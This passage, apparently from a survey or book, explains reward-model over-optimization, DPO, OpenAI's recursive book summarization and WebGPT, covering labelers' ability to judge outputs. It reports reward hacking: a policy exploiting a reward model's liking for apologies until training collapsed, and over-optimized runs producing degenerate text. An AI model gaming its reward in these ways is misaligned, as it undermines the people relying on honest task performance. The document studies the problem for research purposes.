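More recent work has asked how far a policy can safely go with a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

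$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds roughly the logarithm of $M$, moving further from the starting model brings no benefit and risks over-optimization. More comparisons raise the limit, but very slowly. Going from 64,000 to 128,000 would raise the achievable gain by about 3%. The theory behind the formula assumes that the qualities of different responses are independent and follow a bell curve, which real responses need not do, although the formula fitted the experiments closely.

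Current systems still have this problem. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy kept producing apologies, which raised its score, until training collapsed. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), treats limits on a policy's drift as a central remedy but argues that they are not enough alone because they don't correct an unreliable reward.

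### Was reinforcement learning necessary?

The 2020 project collected people's preferences between summaries and used reinforcement learning to train a model on a score for the whole text. As critics pointed out at the time, these two ideas don't depend on each other. The score could have come from another source, and the preferences could have been used in another way, so the success of the combination doesn't show that both parts were needed.

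When best-of-$n$ and PPO reached the same average reward, labelers judged their summaries about equally good. This is evidence that reinforcement learning wasn't necessary for quality, at least over the range the researchers tested. Its advantage is that it takes less compute after training, because a best-of-64 system has to write 64 summaries for each one it returns. The human preferences mattered more. When the researchers used best-of-$n$ to maximize ROUGE instead of the reward model's score, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level.

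The critics also asked why labelers couldn't mark the bad words so that the researchers could train the model directly on those marks. That might work for an invented name or date, but it would work less well for the beach-date summary. The man really had been in a relationship for three years, and the summary was misleading because of what a reader would infer from the whole sentence. Comparing whole summaries can capture that kind of error.

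*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to keep the preferences and drop reinforcement learning. The method, usually called DPO, has no separate reward model either, and its developers tested it on TL;DR among other tasks. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, given earlier, in which a summary's probability depends on its reward. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out how to rearrange that formula so that the reward depends on the probability instead:

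$$r = \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\rho} + \text{a constant for each post}$$

As before, $\pi$ and $\rho$ are the summary's probabilities under the policy and the starting model. Putting this into the 2017 preference formula makes the constant cancel, because both summaries are of the same post:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left[-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_A}{\rho_A} - \log\frac{\pi_B}{\rho_B}\right)\right]}$$

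Researchers can then adjust the policy directly to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, without needing it to write anything during training. The DPO paper reported that, with almost no tuning, the method performed as well as or better than existing methods, including PPO.

DPO doesn't remove over-optimization. The 2023 paper left this as an open question, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO and related methods. The 2024 study used GPT-4's preferences in place of people's, and Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Correcting for length during training didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse. The weakness therefore comes from optimizing too hard on limited preference data, with or without a separate reward model.

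Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 project in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, and trained DPO models and ordinary reward models on the same OpenAI comparisons in the same order. At all three model sizes, DPO was worse at predicting which summary people preferred in new comparisons. The team suspected that DPO's task is harder, because a reward model can change one score while DPO must change the probabilities of many tokens. With their $\beta$ of 0.05, DPO can predict an 88% preference for one summary only if training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by about $2 \times 10^{17}$. A model that predicts preferences less accurately doesn't necessarily write worse summaries, so this result doesn't settle which method is better.

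Huang and colleagues also showed that other groups could make the reinforcement learning work. They used publicly available Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and documented more than 20 details that mattered, such as giving a fixed low reward to summaries that never ended. Quality improved with model size, as in 2020. GPT-3.5, as the judge, preferred their best model's summaries to the references nearly 80% of the time. The models trained with feedback beat the supervised ones at every summary length, though the judge also tended to favor longer summaries.

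Two of the four runs with the smallest model over-optimized. They earned higher rewards than the other runs, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. Their summaries had started to run words together without spaces. The smallest reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, while the two larger ones agreed on more than 70%. Huang's team reused OpenAI's labels and had a language model judge the results, so the reproduction supports the training method but provides little evidence about how hard it is to collect good labels.

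### Judgments or demonstrations?

The feedback models also had an advantage that neither DPO nor the reproduction addresses. They learned from careful judgments by trained labelers, while the supervised models they beat learned only from summaries that Reddit users wrote casually. A model that imitated those users perfectly would be preferred to their summaries only about half the time. The supervised model was preferred 43% of the time, which is close to that limit, so much of the feedback models' lead may have come from better human data.

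A fairer test would have given labelers the same number of hours to write good summaries and trained a supervised model on those. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged this but said it was too expensive. Their comparisons had already taken thousands of hours of labelers' time, and reinforcement learning for the larger model had taken the equivalent of about 320 days on one GPU. On cost, OpenAI noted that its small feedback model beat a supervised model ten times larger, so feedback could be cheaper than building a bigger model. But that supervised model had also learned from the Reddit users' summaries.

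The researchers expected judgments to be more useful than demonstrations when writing a good example takes great skill or a lot of time. That is plausible, but a 48-token summary of a Reddit post takes neither. In its next project, the team compared the two kinds of data on books, which take much longer to summarize well.

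## Can people supervise a summary of a book they have not read?

It was impractical for people to read a whole novel for every comparison, so Wu and colleagues cut each book into short passages, had the model summarize them, and had people judge the later steps from those summaries alone. The model occasionally summarized a new book about as well as a person, but usually did much worse. Labelers could supervise each step without having read the book, but they couldn't see mistakes that only a reader of the whole book would notice. Several of the model's failures were of that kind.

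### From passages to a whole book

A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, at chapter boundaries or blank lines where possible, and the model summarizes each passage. The program then joins the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarizes each group the same way. This repeats until one summary covers the whole book.

A passage from the middle of a novel can refer to "she" without saying who she is, so the model also received as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit. The GPT-3 models available to the team could process only 2,048 tokens at once, including the new summary. When the model was summarizing a passage, this left room for about ten earlier summaries of the maximum length.

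The team first trained separate models for the passages and the second level, but found that a single model for every level worked better. Training largely followed the 2020 procedure, except that the model first learned to imitate summaries written by trained labelers. Each run of reinforcement learning started from the latest imitation model, because repeated runs made the summaries less varied. At one point the model strongly favored summaries that began with a character's name and the word "reflects."

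Because labelers preferred longer summaries, Wu and colleagues also changed the instructions to ask labelers how good each summary was for its length. Length then made little difference to the ratings.

### A 100,000-word novel

At 1.3 tokens per word, a novel of 100,000 words has about 130,000 tokens, or 217 passages of 600 tokens. The table shows how the process would summarize such a novel, using the group sizes and length limits from the paper's appendix, with tokens converted to words.

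| Level | Tasks | Text to summarize | Longest summary allowed | Share of the book covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 217 | One passage, about 460 words | 100 words | 0.5% |
| Second | 20 | About 11 summaries, up to 1,100 words | 150 words | 5% |
| Third | 3 | 6 or 7 summaries, up to 1,000 words | 300 words | A third |
| Top | 1 | 3 summaries, up to 900 words | 300 words | All |

The team's real books were similar, averaging about 200 passages and 20 second-level tasks, and usually needed the same four levels. Each step typically shortens the text by a factor of five to ten. The final summary has at most one word for every 330 in the novel.

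A labeler who compares two versions of the final summary first reads up to 900 words, none of them from the novel. Labelers see the original text only in the passage tasks, which make up nine tenths of all tasks.

### Where the factor of 50 comes from

Labelers took over 12 hours on average to read a whole book and over an hour more to summarize it. When the work was divided into smaller tasks, each task generally took 10 to 15 minutes, whether the labeler wrote one summary or compared three. Thirteen hours is 52 times 15 minutes, hence the estimate that each piece of data would take over 50 times as long to collect without dividing the work. Wu and colleagues calculated that the time spent on about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons would have been enough to summarize at most 2,000 whole books.

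The estimate assumes one summary per reading, but a person who has read a book could judge many summaries of it. If she spent 12 hours reading and then made 50 comparisons at five minutes each, each comparison would take about 19 minutes, including the reading. The researchers acknowledged that sharing the reading time could save a lot, but found it hard to get people to write several distinct summaries of one book. Fifty comparisons about one novel would also teach a model less than fifty about different novels. The true saving could therefore be well below a factor of 50, depending on how much a model learns from repeated judgments of the same book.

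The books had to be split because paying labelers to read them whole would have been costly, and because the model was limited to 2,048 tokens, too few to fit a novel.

### Is it better to judge summaries or to write them?

For the book project, the same trained labelers wrote summaries and compared them. This let Wu and colleagues test the two kinds of data more fairly than in 2020. To save time, they ran the test only on passages from the start of each book, with a 6-billion-parameter model.

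With 5,000 demonstrations and about 5,000 comparisons, the model did about as well as one that imitated 10,000 demonstrations. With 10,000 of each, it clearly beat one that imitated 20,000. By then, imitating more demonstrations was bringing diminishing gains, while adding comparisons was still improving the model.

Comparisons were also quicker to collect than demonstrations. A labeler needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and 4 minutes to write a summary. After reading a passage once, she could compare three summaries of it in pairs, which brought the average time per comparison to 1.8 minutes, including reading. At those speeds, 20,000 demonstrations take about 2,200 hours, while the better-performing mixture of 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons takes about 1,400.

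One comparison carries less than one bit of information, while a written summary may carry thousands. But most of what a written summary contains, such as grammar and ordinary phrasing, is already learned by a trained model. A comparison shows which of the model's own attempts is better, which is probably more useful once those attempts are fairly good. The result supports starting with demonstrations and then switching to comparisons. It doesn't show that comparisons would have worked without demonstrations, because every feedback model in the test was first trained to imitate some.

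### How much of the 2018 proposals did this test?

Wu and colleagues described their method as a form of iterated amplification, in which a person answers a hard question with the help of AI systems that answer smaller ones. It differs from the 2018 proposal in several ways. A fixed program splits the book, instead of a person or a model. Training starts with the passages and moves upward, while the original proposal trained on the whole tree of questions. The team also didn't train a model to give the combined answer directly, which for books would have required a model that could read a whole novel.

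The method also resembles recursive reward modeling if the lower-level summaries are meant to help a person judge the higher-level ones. OpenAI's post presented them this way, as summaries that save people the time of reading the source. But OpenAI instructed labelers to judge each summary only against the text the model had received. At the higher levels, that text was the model's own summaries, so labelers treated those summaries as the source instead of using them as an aid to judging a summary of the book.

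Suppose a passage summary says that a character has died when he has only fainted. At the next level, a careful labeler should reward a summary that repeats the death, because it is faithful to its input. A summary that correctly said he fainted would look wrong. The mistake then reaches the final summary even though everyone has followed the instructions.

Wu and colleagues would have preferred labelers to judge each summary against the part of the book it covered, and to look things up in the original when the lower-level summaries were confusing or contradictory. That would have been much closer to both proposals. The team gave it up because their models could take in so little text, and because it would have complicated their software and made the labelers' work harder.

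### Forty new books

The team took its 40 evaluation books from the most popular of 2020 on the book-review site Goodreads. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and then rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7.

Summaries from the best 175-billion-parameter model received a 6, about the average for human-written summaries, just over 5% of the time and a 5 just over 15% of the time. Most scored 4 or lower, and their average was well below the human one. Feedback training still helped, since the model clearly beat one of the same size trained only by imitation. The difference was smaller for the 6-billion-parameter models.

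The books had to be new because GPT-3 already knew many older ones. When asked NarrativeQA questions without any summary or text, it scored close to or above the best published results. Knowledge of older books could still appear in summaries of new ones. In a summary of *The Ballad of Songbirds and Snakes*, a prequel to the *Hunger Games* novels, the model mentioned characters who appear only in the earlier books.

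One of the weaker summaries, which scored 2, covered Suzanne Redfearn's *In an Instant*, in which a girl dies in a crash and watches over her family and friends as a ghost. Her best friend, Mo, survives. The model wrote that the crash killed Mo, but a few sentences later it described Mo noticing her mother at a wedding. Labelers reported confusion between characters more often than any other problem. They also found that the model missed the main point of many books, as in a summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* that never mentioned he was president.

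All six nonfiction books were among the eleven whose model-written summaries had the highest average ratings. The researchers considered this weak evidence that stories are harder, but it fits what the labelers reported.

### Training on the first 5,000 words

Much of the training data came from the opening of each book. The model's summaries of passages become its input at the next level, so changing how it summarizes passages also changes that input. The team therefore trained on the opening passages until the summaries looked reasonable, then added the first task at the second level, and only later used the whole tree of tasks. That first second-level task and its passages cover roughly the first 5,000 words of a book.

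A model trained only on this opening section summarized whole books about as well as one trained on every level. It learned to combine summaries at the third and top levels without any human judgments of that work. This is encouraging evidence that supervision of easy tasks can carry over to harder ones, but the tasks were unusually alike, since each involved shortening a page or two of text.

The same result is disappointing as a test of assisted judgment. The judgments at the upper levels relied most on the model's earlier work, and adding them brought no measurable benefit. The last large model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it, and the researchers used the earlier one for their main results.

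Wu and colleagues offered several possible reasons. Labelers agreed with each other less when working from less coherent summaries, so judgments from the upper levels were noisier. Also, only about a third of the reinforcement learning tasks involved passages, although passages make up most of the work on a real book. They considered these explanations incomplete and could not rule out a bug, so we can't tell from the experiment whether better data from the upper levels would have helped.

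### Mistakes that labelers could not see

The summaries often read like lists of events. Labelers were told to favor larger themes over lists, especially at the higher levels, but they could reward a theme only if the text they were given contained it.

Small errors also build up. If each of four steps preserves a fact 90% of the time, the fact survives all four only 66% of the time. Readers rated the whole-book summaries much lower than labelers had rated any single step, as one would expect if errors carried over from each step to the next.

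In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks a character for their "hand." The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and summarized it as a proposal of marriage. A labeler who checks the summary against the same few hundred words may well accept it. More labels of the same kind would not fix the error, just as they would not have fixed the 2017 robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

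Other information disappears even when nobody makes a mistake. A detail in chapter three of a mystery may turn out to identify the murderer, but the model summarizes chapter three before it reaches the ending. Or an author may show two people slowly coming to resent each other through dozens of brief remarks. A good 100-word summary of each passage would leave out such minor remarks, so the second-level summaries would not mention the resentment. People could rate every step highly even though the final summary missed one of the book's main themes.

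A small experiment in the paper's appendix supports this explanation. The researchers took 100 questions from NarrativeQA and repeated the whole process for each, asking the model at every level to answer the question or keep anything relevant to it. They judged that the final text correctly answered 29, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. The model could evidently find some of the missing information when it was given the question. But it had to go through the entire book again for each one, and a person who wants a summary usually doesn't know in advance which questions matter.

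### Was splitting the book to blame?

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, offered a way to separate the possible causes. They measured how much of the best possible score a system keeps, and divided the loss into three parts:

$$\rho_{\text{system}} = \rho_{\text{task}} \times \rho_{\text{merge}} \times \rho_{\text{model}}$$

The factor $\rho_{\text{task}}$ is the share of the best score that an ideal writer could reach using only perfect notes on every piece of a text. $\rho_{\text{merge}}$ is the share that remains when a real model combines the notes instead of the ideal writer, and $\rho_{\text{model}}$ is the share that remains when the notes contain a real model's mistakes. The three factors multiply, so if each is 0.9, the system keeps about 73% of the best score. Better models can improve $\rho_{\text{merge}}$ and $\rho_{\text{model}}$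 but not $\rho_{\text{task}}$, because even an ideal writer can't recover a theme that is missing from perfect notes.

The 2021 summaries were incoherent partly because of the models that wrote them. *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) used the same basic method of merging summaries, but gave instructions to newer models without training them further. Four proofreaders marked anything confusing in GPT-4's summaries of 100 recent books, and the researchers then had GPT-4 look for the same kinds of error. When the books were split into pieces of 2,048 tokens, it found no such error in 89% of the sentences in GPT-4's summaries and 91% of those in Claude 2's. Splitting a book therefore does not have to make its summary incoherent.

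Larger pieces didn't help in that test. Claude 2 scored 91.1% with pieces of 2,048 tokens and 90.3% with pieces of 88,000. With the larger pieces, it tended to leave out the beginning or middle of a book, in one case the whole first generation of a family saga. But neither the proofreaders nor GPT-4 compared the summaries with the books, so a summary that turned a dance into a marriage proposal could have received a perfect score.

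In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) checked the accuracy of book summaries. They hired 14 people who had already read recent novels for pleasure, so they did not have to pay anyone to read the 26 books. GPT-4 split each summary into separate claims, and the readers checked 3,158 of them.

| Model | Size of pieces, in tokens | Claims that readers judged faithful | Summaries criticized for omissions |
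|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 72% | 85% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 69% | 65% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78% | 65% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 78% | 81% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 91% | 52% |

GPT-4's summaries were more accurate than GPT-3.5 Turbo's, even though both models received pieces of the same size. GPT-4 Turbo received pieces almost 50 times larger but was no more accurate than GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus was the most accurate, and it often saw a whole book at once because the books averaged about 121,000 tokens. But Kim and colleagues did not test it with small pieces, so we can't tell from these figures how much seeing more of the book helped.

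Giving models the whole book didn't solve the problem of choosing what to include. Readers criticized about half of Claude 3 Opus's summaries for leaving out something important, and all the models often omitted key events and themes. At least a fifth of Claude's summaries gave too much weight to the ending. The 2021 model tended instead to concentrate on earlier material.

Some of the errors that built up in the 2021 system came from merging summaries without the original text, which designers can change while still splitting the book. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, gave models sentences from the original text when they merged summaries. They tested this with two Llama 3.1 models on court documents and on books published after 2022. The most successful version kept the intermediate summaries and added important sentences from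 the source as evidence. It usually scored better than both ordinary merging and summarizing the whole text at once. This is close to what Wu and colleagues had wanted to do, except that only the model consulted the source. They measured the improvement only with automatic scores, so its size is uncertain.

Splitting a text can help even a model that can read all of it. Xu and colleagues tested models from 2024 on texts of 128,000 tokens and found that summaries scored higher when the models worked on pieces, because they made more mistakes on long inputs. The larger Llama 3.1 model did best with pieces of about 8,000 tokens. But splitting worked badly when models had to infer characters from long dialogue scripts, where the evidence was spread across many pieces. The summaries were also scored with ROUGE, and a ROUGE score would barely drop if a summary missed a theme.

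Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can take in about a million tokens, on 25 classics. Each model summarized every book five times from the full text and five times from memory. The same two models judged which summaries were more complete. Summaries from the full text usually won easily. For *The Count of Monte Cristo*, at nearly half a million words, summaries from memory sometimes won by a wide margin. They also did well on *Ulysses* and, for Gemini, on *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy*.

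For some long or unusual books, a model given the entire text left out more than it did when working from memory. Some of what it recalled may have come from other people's summaries in its training data. The judges were asked about completeness and did not check the summaries against the books, so an invented event could have counted in a summary's favor. The researchers themselves read some of the summaries for the four books and generally agreed with the judges.

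The later studies suggest that weak models caused much of the incoherence and confusion in the 2021 summaries, and that merging summaries without the source text added to the errors. Splitting a book into parts can lose themes scattered across it, however good the model is, but models that see the whole book also miss themes.

### Checking a model that reads the whole book

OpenAI split books into passages in 2021 because models couldn't take in a whole book at once and people didn't have 12 hours to read a novel before judging each summary. Models that accept longer inputs remove the first reason but not the second. The 2021 method also let someone who doubted a claim in the final summary trace it through the lower-level summaries to a passage and read a page of the original. A model that summarizes the book in one step doesn't allow this unless its designers add a way to trace claims.

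Even people who know the book need a lot of time to check a summary. The readers in *FABLES* took about 11 hours to check five summaries of roughly 600 tokens each. Half of the false claims the researchers classified could be refuted only by indirect reasoning about the story, because no single sentence contradicted them.

Kim and colleagues also had models do the checking. The best method gave Claude 3 Opus the entire book and one claim at a time. It recognized true claims well, but for false claims it scored only 0.58 out of 1 on a measure that combines how many it caught with how often the claims it flagged were actually false. It caught none of the false claims in its own summaries, although the test included very few.

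Later work has also split the checking into parts. *LongNovel* (2026) reports tests in which newer models looked for invented claims in summaries of novels. Checking small parts of a summary against parts of the novel used far fewer tokens than checking against the whole text. GPT-5.2-chat did best with parts of moderate size and was less accurate when a part was large enough to combine several unrelated claims.

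This works best for a claim that a single passage can confirm or refute. One reader in *FABLES* had to check whether a novel dealt with the scars of colonialism. Having read the book, she could tell at once whether such claims were true, but she struggled to find quotations that proved them.

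## Did citations in WebGPT make factual answers easier to judge?

Labelers in the book project could always compare a summary with a text, even when that text was the model's own earlier work. A general question, such as why some words count as "bad," comes with no text, so a labeler has to know the subject already or research it to judge an answer. OpenAI's WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web, collected quotations as it browsed and cited them in its answers. Labelers who knew little about a subject could then check an answer against the quotations. This check only showed whether the quotations supported the answer, which could still be false.

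### Who built it, and why

*WebGPT* (Nakano et al., 2021) lists Reiichiro Nakano, Jacob Hilton, Suchir Balaji and John Schulman as joint leaders. Schulman, the last author and one of the paper's contacts, is a co-founder of OpenAI known for reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO. Jeff Wu, Long Ouyang and William Saunders, who worked on the alignment team's summarization and critique projects, contributed advice or code. The acknowledgments credit Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano with suggesting the project, and Dario Amodei with suggesting work on factual errors. So people concerned with alignment suggested the project, but a different group carried it out.

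Schulman said on the podcast TalkRL that WebGPT also grew out of World of Bits, a project from years earlier in which OpenAI tried to train agents to use web browsers by looking at the pixels on the screen. OpenAI gave up on it because it was too early. GPT-3 could work with the text of a page, which made the idea feasible again. GPT-3 also produced a lot of plausible nonsense, and the team wanted to make it more reliable. They began with trivia questions, found it fairly easy to improve the answers with web search, and moved on to questions that need answers of a paragraph or more.

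In his post *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, Hilton presented WebGPT as an early attempt to build language models that rarely state "negligent falsehoods". In an interview for *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*, he said most of WebGPT's benefit came from practice at aligning models and suggested that it might count as work on scalable oversight.

### Judging support instead of truth

Labelers judged whether a claim was supported by a reliable reference or was common knowledge, without having to research for themselves whether it was true. Nakano and colleagues thought such research would be too difficult and subjective, because claims can be technical or vague. The team could also write a clearer procedure for checking support, which they expected to make labelers agree more often.

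In the full procedure, a labeler reads an answer and its references, rates how trustworthy the sources are, and marks how well each claim is supported and how relevant it is. She does the same for a second answer to the same question, then compares the two on several qualities and gives an overall verdict. The instructions were to give most weight to whether an answer contained unsupported information, and then to whether it addressed the question.

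For most of the project, labelers had to complete every step on only 10% of comparisons. On the rest, only the overall verdict was required. The reward model learned only from that verdict, which the researchers reduced to better, worse or equal. Training it to predict some of the other ratings as well did not significantly improve its accuracy. Schulman told TalkRL that this result was frustrating, because a labeler's long work on a comparison ended up as about one bit of information, and that the same thing had happened in other projects.

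Labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one person chose an answer and the other called a tie. These rates are close to those in the 2020 summarization project, although the Reddit questions covered science, history and current events and the labelers were not experts in those subjects. Schulman thought WebGPT had shown that people could give good feedback in a hard domain with the help of citations.

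Citations plausibly made WebGPT's factual answers easier to judge, but the researchers did not have labelers judge the same answers with and without references, so nobody knows how much the references helped. Agreement between labelers is also a poor measure of accuracy here, because two labelers can both trust the same bad source. Nakano and colleagues found that labelers had trouble spotting subtle hallucinations (false statements that look plausible at a glance), so they did not directly test whether WebGPT hallucinated less than GPT-3. They inferred that it did from earlier research on models that look things up and from WebGPT's performance against human answers.

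### A browser made of text

WebGPT browsed the web through text. At each step, it received a written summary containing the question, its past actions and the text at its current place on the page, and it responded with one command. A program carried out the command and wrote a new summary, which was the model's only record of what it had done.

| Command | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query to Microsoft's Bing and shows the results |
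| Click, back, top, scroll | Moves between pages or within a page |
| Find in page | Goes to the next place where some text appears |
| Quote | Saves a passage as a reference if it appears on the current page |
| End: answer | Stops browsing and moves on to the answer |
| End: nonsense or controversial | Stops without answering |

The quote command matters most for the judge. When the model quoted a passage, the program searched the page for it and saved it, with the page's title and domain, only if it found a match. This prevented the model from inventing a passage or attributing one to a page it had not visited, though it could still choose a misleading one.

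Browsing continued until the model stopped or reached the maximum number of actions (100 in the main evaluations) or the maximum total length of quotations. If it had saved at least one quotation, it then wrote its answer from the question and those quotations. To prevent copying, the researchers removed links to Reddit and Quora and blocked any page that shared a run of ten words with the question or with Reddit's answer.

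To answer a randomly chosen question about why certain words are "bad," the best model saved five quotations from three websites. It explained that each word has its own history, that such words tend to concern things people avoid discussing in public, and that people often use them when emotional. All three citations lead to a single Vermont Public Radio page, and the answer follows that page's wording closely. A labeler could confirm in a minute or two that the page supported the whole answer, but would not learn whether other sources agreed.

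### Five thousand hours of work

GPT-3 had not been trained on the browser's commands, so contractors answered questions in a graphical version of the browser, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate their commands and answers. The researchers collected 6,209 of these demonstrations and 21,548 comparisons between pairs of answers. About 92% of the demonstrations and 98% of the comparisons used questions from "Explain Like I'm Five," a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

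Each demonstration took about 15 minutes and each comparison about 10, for a total of roughly 5,100 hours. The 56 contractors were generally well educated. Five of them supplied about half of the data, so the model was trained largely on a few people's judgments of which sources were convincing.

The researchers trained the reward model as in 2020, on about 16,000 comparisons, and kept the rest for evaluation. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the imitation model's average score by about 0.13, enough to win about 53% of comparisons with the earlier version. Doubling the model's size raised the score by about 0.09.

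The researchers then used the reward model for reinforcement learning, with PPO and a KL penalty as in 2020, and for best-of-$n$ sampling. Browsing took many steps, so during reinforcement learning they had the policy write 15 extra answers from the same quotations after each browsing session. This roughly halved the number of attempts it needed to learn.

### Why 64 attempts beat reinforcement learning

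In best-of-64, the imitation model browsed and answered 64 separate times, and the answer the reward model scored highest was kept. Labelers preferred these answers to the imitation model's ordinary ones 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the reinforcement learning policy's answers. Those rates correspond to gains of about 0.75 and 0.32 points on the reward model's scale, so best-of-64 gained more than twice as much.

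Nakano and colleagues suggested several reasons why best-of-64 did better than reinforcement learning. The web is unpredictable, and 64 attempts can visit many more sites than a single attempt. If a promising search leads to a poor page, a single attempt may have to use it, while best-of-64 can discard that attempt afterward. The reward model had also learned mainly from answers produced by the imitation model and best-of-$n$, so it may have scored those more reliably than the reinforcement learning policy's answers. That policy was more likely to suffer from the over-optimization seen in 2020. Reinforcement learning also has many settings to tune.

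Applying best-of-$n$ to the reinforcement learning policy brought little further improvement. Both methods optimize the same imperfect score, and reinforcement learning makes a policy's attempts more alike, which leaves less to choose from. The researchers did not test these explanations separately. They found that carefully tuning the imitation model closed much of the initial gap between it and reinforcement learning, so a poorly tuned baseline would have exaggerated the benefit of reinforcement learning.

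Each additional attempt at an answer takes more computation, and the researchers found that drawing a moderate number of answers worked best for a fixed computing budget. They used best-of-4 for a model with 760 million parameters, best-of-16 for 13 billion and best-of-64 for 175 billion, and chose these three models for their main evaluations.

### How far does best-of-64 move the model?

The formula given earlier for the KL divergence of best-of-$n$ comes from comparing how often best-of-$n$ and the imitation model return a particular answer. Suppose a fraction $u$ of the imitation model's answers score below that answer. If one attempt produces it, best-of-$n$ returns it only if the other $n-1$ attempts all score lower, which has probability $u^{n-1}$. Any of the $n$ attempts could produce it, so best-of-$n$ returns it about $n\,u^{n-1}$ times as often as the imitation model does.

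With $n$ at 64, the very best answer becomes 64 times as common. An answer that beats 99% of the others becomes 34 times as common, and one that beats 90% of them becomes about a twelfth as common as before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the winning answers. Among winners, $\log u$ averages $-1/n$, so

$$KL = \log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

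For $n = 64$, this is $4.16 - 0.98$, or about 3.2 nats. A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, and each nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7, so a typical winning answer is about 24 times as common as it was under the imitation model.

The researchers stopped training their largest reinforcement learning policy at a divergence of about 12 nats from the imitation model, which corresponds to a probability ratio of over 160,000. That was almost four times the divergence of best-of-$n$, yet labelers preferred the best-of-$n$ answers. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, best-of-$n$ makes better use of a small divergence but is impractical for a large one, because its divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. OpenAI's reinforcement learning had typically reached about 10 nats before real quality began to fall, and best-of-$n$ would need about 60,000 attempts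 per answer to reach the same divergence.

The formula gives an upper limit on the divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved this and showed that the true value can be much lower. Suppose a model says "yes" or "no" with equal probability and the reward model prefers "yes." Best-of-64 will almost always return "yes," about twice as often as before, so the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, although the formula gives 3.2.

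The formula is inaccurate when several attempts produce the same output. WebGPT's attempts involved long browsing sessions and paragraph-length answers, so repeats should have been very rare. Beirami and colleagues derived a bound that puts the error for best-of-64 below 0.01 nats if no complete attempt had more than a one-in-a-million chance of occurring.

### Better than people's answers?

The researchers first compared the best model's answers with those contractors had written using the same browser, on questions the model had not trained on. Labelers followed the usual procedure and saw references for both answers. They preferred the model's answer 56% of the time, with ties counted as half. Nakano and colleagues took this as a sign that feedback was essential, since imitation alone would not normally exceed 50%, though they allowed that an imitator could do so by being less erratic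 than the people it copied. The comparison somewhat favored the model, which could choose among 64 attempts while a contractor made one.

The second test compared the model's answers with the highest-voted answers on Reddit. Reddit answers seldom have citations, so the researchers removed citations and references from the model's answers. They hired new contractors, gave them brief instructions, and told them to use a search engine to check any claim that wasn't obvious. These contractors preferred the model's answers 69% of the time. The best earlier system, by Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues, had won 23% of the time against the same kind of answer, though it used far less computing power.

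The researchers trusted the first result more, even though the second, the comparison with Reddit users' answers, is more impressive. They argued that people find it hard to judge accuracy without references, even with a search engine. That comparison was also not fully blind, because the model's style differed from that of Reddit users. People on the forum want original, simple explanations, but the judges had not been told to look for these. Many questions there also receive only a few low-effort answers.

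The third test, TruthfulQA, consists of short questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. The gap comes from answers such as "I have no comment," which count as true but uninformative. WebGPT did better than GPT-3 on both measures but worse than people. The researchers cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens, which accidentally left around 3% of them empty, and these also counted as true but uninformative. People judged WebGPT's answers, while an automatic classifier judged GPT-3's.

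An experiment on trivia questions comes closest to an independent check, because the correct answers are known. GPT-3 answered 58.7% of them correctly alone and 69.5% when it could read an answer from WebGPT. The researchers used the imitation model without best-of-$n$, so the result shows the value of searching the web but doesn't measure the effect of human comparisons.

### Well supported and wrong

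One TruthfulQA question asks whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish. WebGPT answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true, and cited an unreliable source. GPT-3 replied that it had no comment. A labeler who only compares WebGPT's answer with its quotation will find that they match, so to reject the answer she has to recognize that the source is unreliable.

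Nakano and colleagues had asked labelers to rate sources for this reason, but they thought the model had learned little of the nuance. They suspected it did badly because its training questions from Reddit were rarely so misleading. They suggested training it on questions chosen to make it fail, while paying close attention to how labelers judged sources.

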